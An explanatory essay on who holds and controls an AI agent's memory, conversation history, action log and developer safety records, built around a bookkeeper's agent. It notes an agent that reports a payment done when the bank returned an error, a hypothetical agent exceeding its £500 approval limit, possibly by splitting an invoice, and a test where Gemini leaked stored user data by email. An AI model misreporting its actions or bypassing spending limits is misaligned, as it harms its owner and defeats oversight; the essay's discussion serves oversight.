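# Who should control an AI agent's memory and logs when the user owns the deployment

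## What an agent records, who holds it, and what control means

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for someone, such as sorting mail, writing code or paying bills. Unlike a plain chatbot, it takes actions, and it often carries information from one session to the next. Its records include notes about the people and jobs it deals with, the text of its conversations and a list of its actions. More than one party can claim these records. The person or company that runs the agent pays for it and is responsible for its work. The company that trained the model may want to look at the records to catch misuse, and the people whose letters and invoices pass through the agent may prefer that neither of them keep anything.

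The question of who should control these records is hard to answer as it stands, because "control" covers several separate powers and the records may sit on different computers. For example, one party can store a file without permission to open it, while another can order its deletion without ever having a copy.

The example used throughout is a self-employed bookkeeper who runs an agent on her own computer. She chose the software and sets its permissions. The agent calls a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers and answers requests over the internet. It reads her clients' mail, picks out the invoices and pays them up to a limit of £500, above which it has to ask her. She owns the deployment as fully as anyone who relies on a hosted model can.

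### Model, harness and agent

*The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026), written for LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is all the code and configuration that isn't the model. A model takes in text, images or sound and mostly outputs text. On its own it cannot run code, look anything up, or keep anything from one call to the next. The harness provides these abilities. When the bookkeeper's agent opens a client's email, the model only outputs text requesting the mail tool; the harness fetches the message, appends it to the text so far and calls the model again with all of it. Even an ordinary chat works like this, with a loop that resends the earlier messages each time the user types a new one.

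What an agent "remembers" about a client need not be stored in the model. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), an explainer for the law firm ZwillGen, distinguishes what a model learned in training, which its parameters encode, from what it receives during the current interaction and what the application retains for later. Chatting almost never changes the parameters. What the application retains is typically in storage that its operator can search, and it may carry the same legal duties of access, correction and deletion as any other database of personal information. The Data Transfer Initiative, which works on moving personal data between services, makes a similar point in *The shifting locus of AI portability*, that the data that personalises an agent has always been somewhat separate from the model because some harness had to load it.

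Training is the exception. According to *Data usage* by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the company trains new models on data from consumer accounts when the user has the relevant setting on, and keeps that data for five years. Text used in training can leave traces in the model's parameters, which nobody can find and correct like a line in a file. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' data unless they choose to provide it. The bookkeeper pays for her model calls on business terms, so the place to look for her records is the harness and the servers it connects to.

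People use these words loosely. The Data Transfer Initiative notes that Anthropic's documents describe its coding tool, Claude Code, as a harness around Claude, but the ordinary Claude chat app also has memory and guardrails, which are harness functions. A customer who subscribes to such an app gets the model and harness together and may never learn that they are separate.

### Four kinds of record

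Harnesses keep more than memories. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, includes task ledgers, permissions, credentials and audit trails in the state that an agent carries between sessions. It also finds that researchers have worked more on accumulating and retrieving this state than on governing it or giving it up. Four kinds of record matter most for control. The sample entries here are made up and show what the bookkeeper's agent might record.

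Agent memory is information that the harness keeps between sessions and feeds back to the model:

```
- Harlow Joinery: pay suppliers on the last Friday of the month.
- Mr Harlow answers slowly when cash is short. Phone him.
```

Mr Harlow never told anybody about his cash flow. The agent inferred it from his emails, which is a normal way for agents to form memories. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) cites earlier research on ChatGPT in which users had initiated only 4% of the memory entries, while 28% of entries contained personal information. Loomba and Leong point out that California's privacy law treats an inference as personal information if a company uses it to profile a consumer. The guess about Mr Harlow's cash flow may therefore have the same legal status as his address.

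Conversation history is the stored text of past exchanges between people and the agent:

```
12 Nov 2026, 09:12. Bookkeeper: "Pay anything under £500
that falls due this week. Ask me about the rest."
```

The transcript is fuller than memory but less tidy. If the user reverses an instruction a week later, both versions stay in the transcript. *Agent memory*, a guide from an industry body called the Agentic AI Foundation, gives this as a reason not to use a transcript as a substitute for memory.

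The action log is the time-stamped record of what the agent did, including the results that came back:

```
2026-11-12T09:14:31Z  pay_invoice  payee="Northgate Timber"
amount=412.50 GBP  client="Harlow Joinery"  result=ok
```

Software often stores the action log with the conversation. OpenAI's stored conversation objects, for example, can contain messages, tool calls and tool outputs. But the two records have different uses. An agent can write "I have paid Northgate" to the bookkeeper when the bank returned an error, and the action log will still contain the bank's reply.

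She never sees the last kind. The safety record is data that a developer or host derives from the traffic in order to detect misuse:

```
request 7f3a91  category=fraud  severity=low  flagged=no
```

Microsoft runs classifiers, small models that sort text, on the prompts and outputs of the OpenAI models it hosts on its Azure cloud service. The classifiers look for categories of harm and assign severity levels. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these can contain prompts and responses as well as classifier outputs. Such a log is partly a copy of the conversation history and partly a safety record, and the two parts can be kept for different lengths of time. For example, Anthropic retains classifier results even for customers with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing a request.

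### The parties

The bookkeeper is the owner, the person or organisation that runs an agent as its own deployment. She is also the deployer, the person or organisation that puts the agent into use and sets its task and permissions. In a bigger business the two may be separate. For example, an accountancy firm may own the agent while a contractor sets it up and decides which mailboxes it can open. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains in *Data protection and privacy risks* that a deployer typically controls what actions the agent may take, such as by setting a spending limit, and what information it may reach. The ICO adds that organisations stay responsible for the personal information they use, however much the agent does on its own.

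When an organisation owns a deployment, the owner and the staff who use it are different parties. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes the Compliance API, through which business customers can obtain records of their staff's use. These records include transcripts of sessions on users' own machines, which Anthropic stores for six years unless the organisation has set a shorter period. In this case, "the user controls the logs" could mean that the employer controls them or that the employee who typed the words does.

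The developer is the company that trained the model. The host is whoever runs the computers on which the model or the harness executes. The bookkeeper's agent has two hosts, because she runs the harness on her own machine and the developer runs the model on its servers. The developer and host can also be different companies. For example, Amazon's Bedrock service runs Claude models that Anthropic trained. Anthropic states that the cloud provider is the "data processor" in that case, the legal term for a party that handles personal data on another's behalf. When a customer calls the same model directly from Anthropic, Anthropic is the processor. The ICO lists the difficulty of settling these roles along an agent's supply chain among the new data protection risks from agents.

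The agent also handles the data of third parties, who may have no dealings with anyone else on this list. Mr Harlow hired a bookkeeper, but his supplier at Northgate Timber had no part in that and has never heard of the developer whose servers receive the supplier's invoices. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when people don't know that an organisation is using their information and so cannot exercise their rights over it.

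### Four forms of owning the deployment

People say that they own their agent in at least four quite different situations.

A customer with a subscription app runs the agent inside the developer's product. The developer's servers hold all four kinds of record, and the customer gets a settings page. In Claude, according to a guide from Syracuse University, the service extracts details such as the user's role and preferences after each chat and stores them as a running summary, which the user can view and edit. Jarin and colleagues audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026 and found, across about 3,800 sessions, that the memory users could see contained on average about 20% less than the auditors found in storage. They invented two users with personal details too unusual for an agent to guess from general knowledge, had them chat with each service, and later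 asked the agents questions to see which details came back. Because the auditors had no inside access and could count only the details the agents revealed when questioned, the true gap may be larger.

In the bookkeeper's deployment, her own harness calls a hosted model. Memory here can be files she opens in a text editor. OpenClaw, a harness that people run on their own machines, writes memory as plain text files in a folder on the owner's disk, and its *Memory overview* says there is "no hidden state". Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a similar arrangement for programmers who build their own harness. The model outputs a request to view, create, edit or delete a file, and the owner's application carries it out on storage the owner controls.

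Her disk does not hold the only copy. The harness loads the memory file into the prompt at the start of a session, and the prompt goes to the developer's servers, as do the emails the agent reads and the results of its tool calls. Claude Code, for example, stores session transcripts unencrypted on the user's machine for 30 days by default, and on a standard business account Anthropic also keeps the data for 30 days. If the bookkeeper used it and deleted her folder on the first evening, Anthropic would still keep its copy for another 29 days. Before fetching a web page, Claude Code also sends the site's hostname to Anthropic to check against a blocklist. It does this whichever company hosts the model, unless the user has turned the check off.

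An agent hosted in the owner's cloud account keeps its harness and files on computers that the owner rents from a company such as Amazon or Google. Where the model traffic goes depends on which product the owner picked. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention on every platform for its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the data stays in Amazon's cloud with Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic handles it with Claude Platform on AWS, which also runs through Amazon. Agents that the developer hosts are closer to the subscription app. Anthropic keeps the transcripts of its Managed Agents service on its own systems until the customer deletes them, except in a self-hosted version where the customer stores them.

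If the owner's machine runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), no developer needs to be involved. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system built for this. It runs storage, retrieval and governance on the organisation's own hardware, though one of its three modes uses an outside provider. Whether data stays on the machine depends as much on configuration as on ownership. To keep the extraction of memories local, OpenClaw tells users to choose a local model and local fallbacks. If the fallback is a hosted model, a crash on the owner's machine can send the clients' mail to a developer.

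| Record | Subscription app | Owner's harness, hosted model | Agent in owner's cloud account | Open-weight model on owner's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent memory | Developer's servers | Owner's disk; its text also reaches the developer in prompts | Owner's cloud storage; its text also reaches the model's host in prompts | Owner's disk |
| Conversation history | Developer's servers | Owner's disk, usually with a temporary copy at the developer | Owner's cloud storage; any further copy with the cloud company or the developer, depending on the product | Owner's disk |
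| Action log | Developer's servers | Owner's disk; tool calls and results also in the developer's copy of the traffic | Owner's cloud storage; tool calls and results also in any copy of the traffic | Owner's disk |
| Safety record | Developer's servers | Developer's servers | Cloud company or developer; under some new contracts, partly in the owner's storage | None, unless the owner makes one |

The table leaves out the services the agent acts on. Whichever of the four columns applies, the bookkeeper's bank has its own record of the £412.50 and her mail provider its own copy of the mail. OpenAI warns its customers that outside tools connected to an agent keep data under their own policies. *AI Agents and Memory*, a brief from the US think tank New America, raises the concern that memory spreads over so many services that users can no longer tell what their agent knows or where that knowledge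 is.

### Six powers

Engineers who build memory systems already split control into parts. In *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), which describes a framework for assistants on phones, access control determines who can read, create, modify, delete or share memories. The Agentic AI Foundation asks of any shared memory who owns it, who may read or change it, and what deletion means once others have derived something from it. Neither list treats storage as a power in its own right, which makes sense for an engineer whose company runs the store. For a dispute between an owner and a developer it has to come first. The six powers are these:

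- to hold a record, that is, to have custody of the stored copy;
- to read it;
- to change it, by correcting an entry or adding one;
- to copy it out in a form that another service can use;
- to delete it;
- to admit others to it or exclude them.

On the bookkeeper's own disk, custody more or less brings the other five powers with it, but elsewhere a party can have custody without having all the others. Anthropic holds the retained traffic of its most capable models, but by default none of its staff can read it. When an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look, and each access goes into a log that they cannot alter. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a scheme that Anthropic developed with more than a hundred business customers, the customer can store the activity data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems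 analyse a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse, and flags go to the customer's staff. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, one customer described the arrangement as "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." The quotation comes from promotional material, but the division it describes is real, since Anthropic's systems can read data that the customer holds.

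Subscribers hold none of the agent's records, but they can read part of its memory and change or delete what they can read. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes that users should be able to inspect and edit agent memory, including the characteristics an agent has inferred about them, and that regulators should stop developers from burying the option deep in a menu. This would strengthen users' power to read and change the memory without changing who holds it. The power to export is separate. Some services let users export their memory or chat history, though inconsistently, and a person who can read all of it on a settings page may still have no usable file to take elsewhere.

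The agent writes its own memory, but whoever writes the part of the harness that handles its requests has the final say over changes. With Anthropic's tool, the model can request that a file be overwritten, and the owner's application can validly either comply or return an error. The bookkeeper formally has the final say, but unless she reads code, in practice it belongs to whoever wrote the software she installed.

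Excluding others from an agent's memory can fail even when every setting is correct. Jarin and colleagues tested whether Google's Gemini, when able to send email, would disclose stored information about a user to an outside recipient. It did so at a rate of 31.9%, and the disclosures included highly sensitive details. This was a proof of concept on one agent, so the rate is weak evidence about other products. Still, an agent that answers clients' email and remembers other clients' affairs has both the information and the means to make similar disclosures.

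The bookkeeper has all six powers over the memory file on her disk, but few or none over the developer's copy of the same text, which her harness sent in a prompt. The developer holds that copy, its systems can read it, and the contract sets the ordinary deletion date. If the developer's systems flag a session, Anthropic's terms allow it to keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. Mr Harlow has none of the six powers over either copy. He cannot see the note about his cash flow, and any claim he has on it must come from the law or from the bookkeeper's willingness to act for him.

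## Does owning the deployment make the records yours?

The bookkeeper chose the software, bought the computer and pays for every model call, so it seems natural that the agent's records should be hers. Weinberg and Hawes, investors who co-wrote a post on the subject for the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures, put it this way: "Your memory should always be accessible to you." Investors may profit from the open market in memory tools that the post calls for, but the view has other supporters. Pan, Huang and Yang (2026), in *Memory as Asset*, argue that memory consists of a person's accumulated experience and knowledge and should therefore remain under that person's ownership. Applied to an agent, the argument goes roughly as follows:

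- Premise 1: Whoever owns a machine has a right to what it records.
- Premise 2: An agent's records come from its owner's words and work.
- Premise 3: Nobody else has an equal claim to them.
- Conclusion: The owner should have all six powers over the records, from holding them to deciding who else gets access.

The argument does fairly well against the developer. It does much worse against the people whom the records describe.

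### Owning the machine

Owning the machine is a poor basis for claiming the records, because they are stored on more than one machine. The bookkeeper's laptop holds the memory file, and the developer's servers hold a copy of the text that her harness sent. If owning a machine gives a right to what it records, the developer has as good a right to the server copy as she has to the file on her disk. An owner who rents cloud computers would have an even weaker claim, because the machines belong to Amazon or Google. To avoid this, the owner has to claim the information itself, wherever the copies are, but most legal systems don't treat information as something a person can own.

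In *Who Owns My AI Twin?* (2026), Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues argue for data ownership but concede that most American and European legal scholars have rejected it. Those scholars found no convincing justification for an exclusive right, and nobody had defined "data" precisely enough for it to be an object of property. Data also differs from ordinary goods in that someone can copy Mr Harlow's customer list without depriving him of it, whereas a thief who takes his lathe leaves him unable to use it. Property law is good at settling who may use a thing that only one person can use at a time, but disputes about data are mostly about what other people may do with their copies.

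Legislators have therefore tended to create specific rights. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also has a UK version, lets people ask for a copy of the data about them, have errors corrected and, in some cases, have the data deleted or moved. None of these rights depends on who owns the disk. Legislators can make exceptions, as the US Congress did when it gave car owners the data in their crash recorders. Without such an exception, *Modernizing Data Control* (2020) points out, managing data becomes a matter of access control, and several parties can have access at once.

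Jurcys and colleagues reply that the scholars were thinking of data on big companies' platforms. They say Western property law requires a clearly defined asset, exclusive control over it, and some value to the person who claims it. Data that someone gathers into a private store, on a device or in a personal cloud account, could meet all three requirements. The store has a boundary, only its owner has the key, and people value their data.

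The bookkeeper's memory folder passes this test quite well. But Jurcys and colleagues limit the claim to data inside the private store. Even under a legal theory designed to favour her, she would own only the data on her own disk, where she already has all six powers, and not the developer's copy, which is the one in dispute. Their complaint about the present system, that a right to request a copy leaves the company holding the original, is harder to dismiss. Some critics regard such rights as close to meaningless in practice.

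### What a developer's terms give the owner

A contract can give the owner rights that property law doesn't. Under Anthropic's Commercial Terms (as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms), the customer keeps all rights to its inputs and owns its outputs. That sounds like most of what the bookkeeper wants.

However, the clause begins with "As between the parties", so it only settles matters between her and Anthropic, and Mr Harlow isn't a party. Anthropic also assigns its rights in the outputs only "if any" exist, and there may be none. Terms.Law's *How do other AI platforms compare?* (2024) notes that US law gives no copyright in AI-generated content without a substantial human contribution. A summary of invoices may therefore be hers in the sense that Anthropic won't claim it, but copyright wouldn't stop a competitor who obtained it from reusing it.

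Inputs and outputs are also only some of the records. A classifier's label on her request is neither text she sent nor an answer she received, so the clause doesn't obviously cover the safety record. Rights to the action log are also unclear. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which apply to subscribers, use a separate word, "Actions", for what Claude does on a user's behalf. Users are responsible for all Actions, but the sentence on rights covers only inputs and outputs. A tool call that the model writes may count as an output. If it doesn't, a subscriber is responsible for a payment Claude makes but has no express right to the developer's record of it.

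Owning the text also doesn't prevent the developer from keeping a copy. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the retention required for its most capable models overrides any promise of zero data retention, and the company may review the retained data for safety. For subscribers, the consumer terms allow training on conversations flagged for safety review even if the user has opted out of training. The customer still owns the text, but the developer holds a copy and may use it for certain purposes, so a clause saying "you own your outputs" doesn't give the customer control of the records.

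The consumer terms also require the user to promise that she has all the rights and permissions Anthropic needs to process whatever she submits. A subscriber who pastes in a friend's letter makes that promise about the friend's words, probably without noticing.

### Whose words and work

The claim that the records come from the owner's words and work is most persuasive when an AI system imitates its owner. Jurcys and colleagues write about "AI twins", replicas of a person's knowledge, personality and behaviour. They compare the person's data to a ghost, and the software and servers to its shell. A new company can supply a new shell without changing whose twin it is, but an empty data store is worthless. They conclude that the person who owns the data should own the twin, because the data gives it its value, and that the provider should not be able to separate the two. Tech Policy Press' *Digital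 twins demand a new social contract* makes the same case under the name "data dominion", which includes rights to exclude others and to benefit from the data's value.

This argument doesn't apply well to the bookkeeper's agent. Jurcys and colleagues distinguish twins from agents, which carry out tasks and don't represent anybody, and most of what her agent remembers is about her clients. Their principle may even weaken her claim, because they hold that personal data belongs to the individual from whom it derives or to whom it pertains. The note about Mr Harlow's cash flow is about him, and the agent derived it from his emails, so by that principle it should belong to him.

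Another objection is that the owner didn't produce the records alone, even those about herself. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of companion and assistant agents, found that some systems record what the user said, while others also record their conclusions about the user. These conclusions may be wrong, and the user never confirmed them. In some of these systems, a scoring formula determines what lasts, so a detail the user wanted to keep may fade while a painful moment persists because it was intense. Brcic (2025), in *The Memory Wars*, describes the result as a kind of common sense that only the user and the assistant share, but still recommends that users own it. Users also disagree about ownership. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, one participant insisted that the information was theirs and that the company needed consent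 to see it, while a few others felt they shared ownership of the conversations with the AI.

Two parties can produce something together without both having a claim to it. A carpenter who builds shelves from a customer's wood is paid for the work and doesn't keep the shelves. The developer earns money on every model call, so the bookkeeper can argue that she has already paid for whatever the developer contributed. That is a good argument for something finished, like a shelf, but a memory has to be updated when clients change banks or people change their minds, and payment for past work gives nobody a reason to keep it accurate.

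### Who has a reason to keep a memory accurate

Chen, Qin and Lin (2026), in *Beyond Provenance*, build an economic model of this problem. Two parties maintain a memory: the person it describes, who supplies corrections and feedback, and the platform, which does the engineering. Outside buyers pay to use it. Copying the memory costs nothing, but it goes stale. If Q is its quality, δ the fraction of quality that it loses in each period, and Y the new accuracy that the two parties add, then:

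```
Q(next period) = (1 − δ)·Q + Y
Y = ηS·e + ηP·x + γ·e·x
```

Here e is the person's effort and x is the platform's, ηS and ηP measure how much a unit of each adds, and γ allows the two efforts to reinforce each other. Each party's cost rises with the square of its effort, and neither can bind the other by contract to an exact level of effort. Each use by a buyer also exposes the person to harm, λ, measured on the same scale as the buyers' benefits. At λ = 0.5, one use harms the person half as much as it benefits the buyer who values it most. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody forges memories and that everyone knows the terms, so neither fraud nor ignorance can explain any failure they find.

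Their rights-separation theorem follows from how each party chooses its effort. A party stops when one more unit would cost it more than it would get back. Both parties would put in the ideal effort only if each received the full value of every improvement, but the proceeds can't pay out that value twice. So no single owner, and no split of the proceeds, can get ideal effort from both parties unless someone outside adds money.

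A made-up example, much simpler than theirs, shows the logic. Suppose the bookkeeper puts in effort a and the developer effort b, at costs of a²/2 and b²/2, and the memory is then worth a + b. A party that receives half the value its effort adds does best to put in half a unit of effort, and a party that receives all of it does best to put in a whole unit.

| Who receives the value | a | b | Value | Total cost | Surplus |
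|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper takes all | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Ideal effort from both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The surplus is also 0.5 if the developer takes everything. The size of the loss depends on the two being equally useful, though. If a unit of the developer's effort added only half as much value as a unit of the bookkeeper's, her best share would be 80%. The surplus would then be 0.525, compared with 0.5 if she took everything, a difference hardly worth a dispute.

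The theorem also shows that deciding who may use a memory and receiving income from it have separate effects. In a version of the model with fixed quality and no payment per use, a platform that controls access sells to half of the possible buyers, however large the person's share of the revenue and however much harm she suffers. Giving her more money is therefore no substitute for a say in who may use the memory.

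Chen and colleagues then compare outright ownership by the person and by the platform. In their model, whichever party doesn't own the memory contributes nothing to it. If λ is 0.5 or more, ownership by the person is always better. At λ = 0.1, it is better under their formula only if the person's effort is at least about 1.22 times as productive as the platform's. When the two are about equally productive, sharing the proceeds is better than outright ownership by either. The comparison is starker than real life because it counts only the benefit the parties get from selling the memory. The bookkeeper will correct her agent whoever owns the file, since she could lose a client over a wrong payment.

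The depletion result concerns wider use of a memory. Each additional buyer gains something now but increases the person's exposure, which weakens her reason to keep the memory accurate. If she receives none of the buyers' money, then once half of the possible buyers have access, selling to more of them always reduces the new accuracy that the parties add. Portability and competition can therefore increase access today but leave a poorer stock of memory later. The result barely applies to the bookkeeper, because she isn't selling her memory file and moving it to another harness adds no buyers. The rights-separation theorem still applies to her, because she and the developer divide the benefits of a good memory even with no buyers.

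Chen and colleagues tested this theory only on a simulated economy. Across 36 settings, the depletion formula got the direction of change right at 86.4% of the points where it predicted a change of any size. In the worst case its accuracy was 51%, about chance. They report that an earlier version of the test gave 98.9%, but only because of a rule that discarded half the points. A simulation can show that a result survives a different pattern of demand, but not how much real users do to keep an agent's memory accurate, and the case for sharing depends on that. Chen and colleagues accept that ownership by the platform would be the efficient arrangement if users contributed almost nothing. They also assume a single platform, whereas the AI model's developer, the harness's maker and the host may be three companies.

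Even if the theorem holds in full, it concerns only who gains when a memory improves. It supports giving the developer a continuing share of the value, which fees for each model call may already provide, but not custody, since a developer can earn money from a good memory stored on the bookkeeper's disk. Owners still have reason for concern, because Chen and colleagues also find that a platform does best by keeping memory hard to move and leaving users unaware of what it extracts. In their model, a law that named the user as owner but allowed both practices to continue would not change how widely the platform deploys the memory or how well anyone maintains it.

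### Clients and employees

Chen and colleagues' model assumes that each memory describes one person, which is the restriction they say they are least comfortable with. Real records seldom describe only one person. For *Who are you?* (2026), researchers built an AI impersonator from the lead author's message archive. The author had to go through exchanges with former partners and confidences from close friends, some of whom had since died. The archive was the author's by any ordinary standard, but those friends had not agreed to let a machine use what they had told the author in confidence.

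Under EU law, one record can be personal data about two people. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script, the Court of Justice of the EU held that an examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, even though they were also information about the examiner. The bookkeeper's note about Mr Harlow is similar, because it describes both his habits and her way of handling them. He can ask for a copy and for the correction of errors, and she can't refuse on the grounds that she owns the laptop. But these rights don't let him read the rest of the file or stop her from keeping the accounts he hired her to keep.

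*What should AI forget?* (2026) points out that the GDPR tells organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, but doesn't specify how an assistant should turn something from a passing conversation into lasting memory. It proposes that systems separate what they use once from what they keep, disclose the default rule, and give users a durable way to change it. This would help the bookkeeper, but Mr Harlow would never see the setting because he isn't a user.

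When an employee leaves a firm, the agent's memory may consist largely of her own judgement. *AI tools should copy GitHub's identity model, not your employer's*, a post on a software engineer's personal blog, distinguishes control, which belongs to whoever issued the account, from legal ownership, which depends on the contract. The employer can close a typical workplace account or hand its contents to a successor, and often has good reason to, such as a lawsuit or a client who still needs service. Anthropic's consumer terms warn that an employer's administrator may be able to monitor and control even a personal account if the user signed up with a work email address.

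Employment contracts can go further than account settings. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Once it has been trained who will own my digital twin* (2024) cites the University of Illinois, whose rules give it all intellectual property that employees develop in their work, except traditional academic works such as course notes. The article adds that few people would turn down a job over such a rule, so their consent to it is rather weak.

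The blog post proposes that the firm should keep the record of its projects and the employee should keep what her agents have learned about how she works, each in separate folders that either side can remove. This is sensible for whole files. It is harder for a line like the following, made up for the accountancy firm mentioned earlier:

```
Priya rings Mr Harlow before month end, or he pays late.
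```

The firm would call this knowledge of a client, Priya would call it her way of working, and Mr Harlow would call it his private business. Putting the line in one folder or the other doesn't settle whose it is. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by rejecting ownership altogether. They discuss AI systems that model a particular person's thinking. In one invented example, a designer's AI version answers colleagues in her name. In their view, neither she nor the provider should own it outright, but she should be able to inspect what it has learned, correct it, narrow what it may do, export or delete relevant data, and retire it. Priya and Mr Harlow could both have some of these rights over the same sentence, which exclusive ownership wouldn't allow. But if he wanted it deleted and she wanted to keep it, somebody would have to decide.

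### When the owner becomes responsible for the data

Under the GDPR, the party that decides why and how to use personal data is the "controller". It has to tell people what it does with their data, keep the data secure and answer their requests. The bookkeeper decides that her agent will read clients' mail and what it will look for, so she is the controller for much of what it handles. Where she only follows a client's instructions, such as paying that client's suppliers, she may be a processor. But a processor that starts deciding for itself why to use the data becomes a controller for that use, and keeping a private note about when to phone Mr Harlow looks like such a use.

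She couldn't escape these duties by leaving the files with someone else. In 2018 the Court of Justice considered notes that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took while preaching door to door. It held that the religious community could be a controller of the notes jointly with its members, whether or not the community had access to them. By the same reasoning, an owner whose records all sit on a developer's servers may still be responsible for them, even if she has little control over them.

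The GDPR doesn't apply to what an individual does as part of "a purely personal or household activity", such as writing private letters or keeping an address book. Courts have read this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice refused it to a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page, and in *Ryneš* (2014) it refused it to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the public footpath. An agent that posts online, or that records everyone who walks past the front door, could fall outside the exemption for the same reasons. Paid work also falls outside it, even when done at home. If the bookkeeper let one agent keep her clients and her family in a single memory file, she would have trouble arguing that the file was purely personal.

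Suppose instead that she runs a second agent just for the home, with a microphone in the kitchen, and her brother comes to stay for a month. He never agreed to have his conversations recorded. Jarin and colleagues recommend that services show a short notice whenever they store sensitive information, stating the purpose and how long they will keep it, but the notice would appear only on her screen. As long as the recordings stay within the household, the exemption probably covers her, in which case he has no claim against her under the GDPR. He may have one against the company that provides the service, because the exemption doesn't protect businesses that supply the means of processing data for household use. If the agent runs on an open-weight model on her own computer, there may be no such company. That setup gives an owner the most control over the records, but her brother could then make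 requests about them only to her, and data protection law would not stop her from refusing.

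## What oversight needs: records that can be read and have not been altered

Oversight here means that the owner, an auditor or a regulator can find out what an agent did and why. Holding the records doesn't guarantee this, because the holder may be unable to read them, and other people have little reason to believe records that the holder could have altered.

Suppose Mr Harlow's bank statement shows a payment of £618.40 to a supplier called Calder Fixings. The agent is supposed to ask the bookkeeper before paying anything over £500, but she remembers no such request. Her harness states the limit in the model's instructions but doesn't enforce it in code, so the agent may have overstepped. She needs to know whether it asked, why it paid, and what its memory contained about Calder Fixings at the time. Then she has to convince Mr Harlow that her records are genuine.

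### Reasoning that the owner holds but cannot read

The action log records the time and amount of the payment. To find out why the agent made it, she would look at the model's reasoning, the working text that most current models produce before they answer or call a tool. If her agent runs on Claude, the reasoning on her disk will be in a form she can't read.

Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the company's servers return each stretch of reasoning as a "thinking block", which has a field for readable text and a "signature" containing the full reasoning in encrypted form. The harness sends the signature back with the next request, and the server decrypts it so that the model can carry on from where it stopped. The readable field contains at most a summary written by a different model. On recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the field is empty unless the customer asks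 for summaries, and no setting returns the full text. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, describes looking for the reasoning in the session logs on his own machine and finding no text, just a 600-character signature that only Anthropic had the key to decrypt.

Summaries of the agent's reasoning would help the bookkeeper somewhat. But some models also produce "progress updates", short notes for the person watching the agent, and under the summary setting she couldn't tell the two apart. Questioning the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for a record of its reasoning. Anthropic warns that several models may refuse requests to include their internal reasoning in the answer, and any explanation she got would be new text, not a record from the time of the payment.

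Anthropic encrypts the reasoning mainly to guard against unauthorized distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to extract what advanced models can do, especially their reasoning. The resulting models can gain these capabilities without the safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks. Reasoning can also contain private information, so on some models the servers accept a thinking block only from the account that created it or a linked one. This helps keep a shared or leaked transcript from exposing its reasoning.

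OpenAI also uses encryption for customers who don't let it store their conversations, including those with zero data retention. According to OpenAI's *Websocket events*, these customers can receive the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with the next request. Since the provider keeps nothing between requests, the customer has to keep the agent's working state. An owner whose contract gives her sole custody of that state still can't read the encrypted reasoning.

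The distillation argument is good against strangers who open accounts in bulk but much weaker against an identified customer who wants to read one disputed session. Anthropic's servers already decrypt the blocks whenever a conversation continues, so the company could presumably decrypt a session for an owner or her auditor. An October 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Extended thinking* told customers who needed the full output "in rare cases" to contact the sales team. McCanna understood that this required an enterprise agreement, which a self-employed bookkeeper is unlikely to get.

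The privacy argument also works partly against her. The blocks may discuss Mr Harlow's finances, and if he asked for a copy of everything she holds about him, she couldn't tell whether they do.

How much she loses depends on how far anyone can trust a model's written reasoning. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, which reviewed 22 agentic systems, treats showing users an agent's reasoning and actions in sequence as a means of oversight. It adds that the benefit depends on whether the reasoning reflects the process that led to the action, and that too much detail can overwhelm the user. A model can output a justification that had nothing to do with why it made the payment. Even so, if the written reasoning treated the £618.40 as two invoices of £309.20, each under the limit, the bookkeeper would have a good idea of what to fix.

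The same review advised regulators to address other issues first, because many developers already showed the reasoning voluntarily. It also warned that developers might stop showing it for convenience or under market pressure. The empty fields on Anthropic's newer models suggest that this risk deserved more weight than the voluntary disclosure. An owner who runs an open-weight model on her own machine avoids the problem, since the reasoning is ordinary text that her harness can save.

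### Summaries that only the developer's systems can open

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, the harness or the developer's server replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. OpenAI returns an encrypted summary, which its documentation describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar encrypted item, which customers must send back unmodified.

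An encrypted summary is in one respect worse for oversight than hidden reasoning, because the summary determines which of the owner's instructions the model still has. Suppose the bookkeeper wrote on Monday that she wanted to approve every payment to Calder Fixings, whatever the amount. The server compacted the session on Wednesday, and on Thursday the agent paid Calder without asking her. Because the summary is encrypted, she can't tell whether it left out her instruction or the model failed to follow it. She would fix the first problem by putting the instruction in a file that the harness reloads every time, and the second by setting a limit in code.

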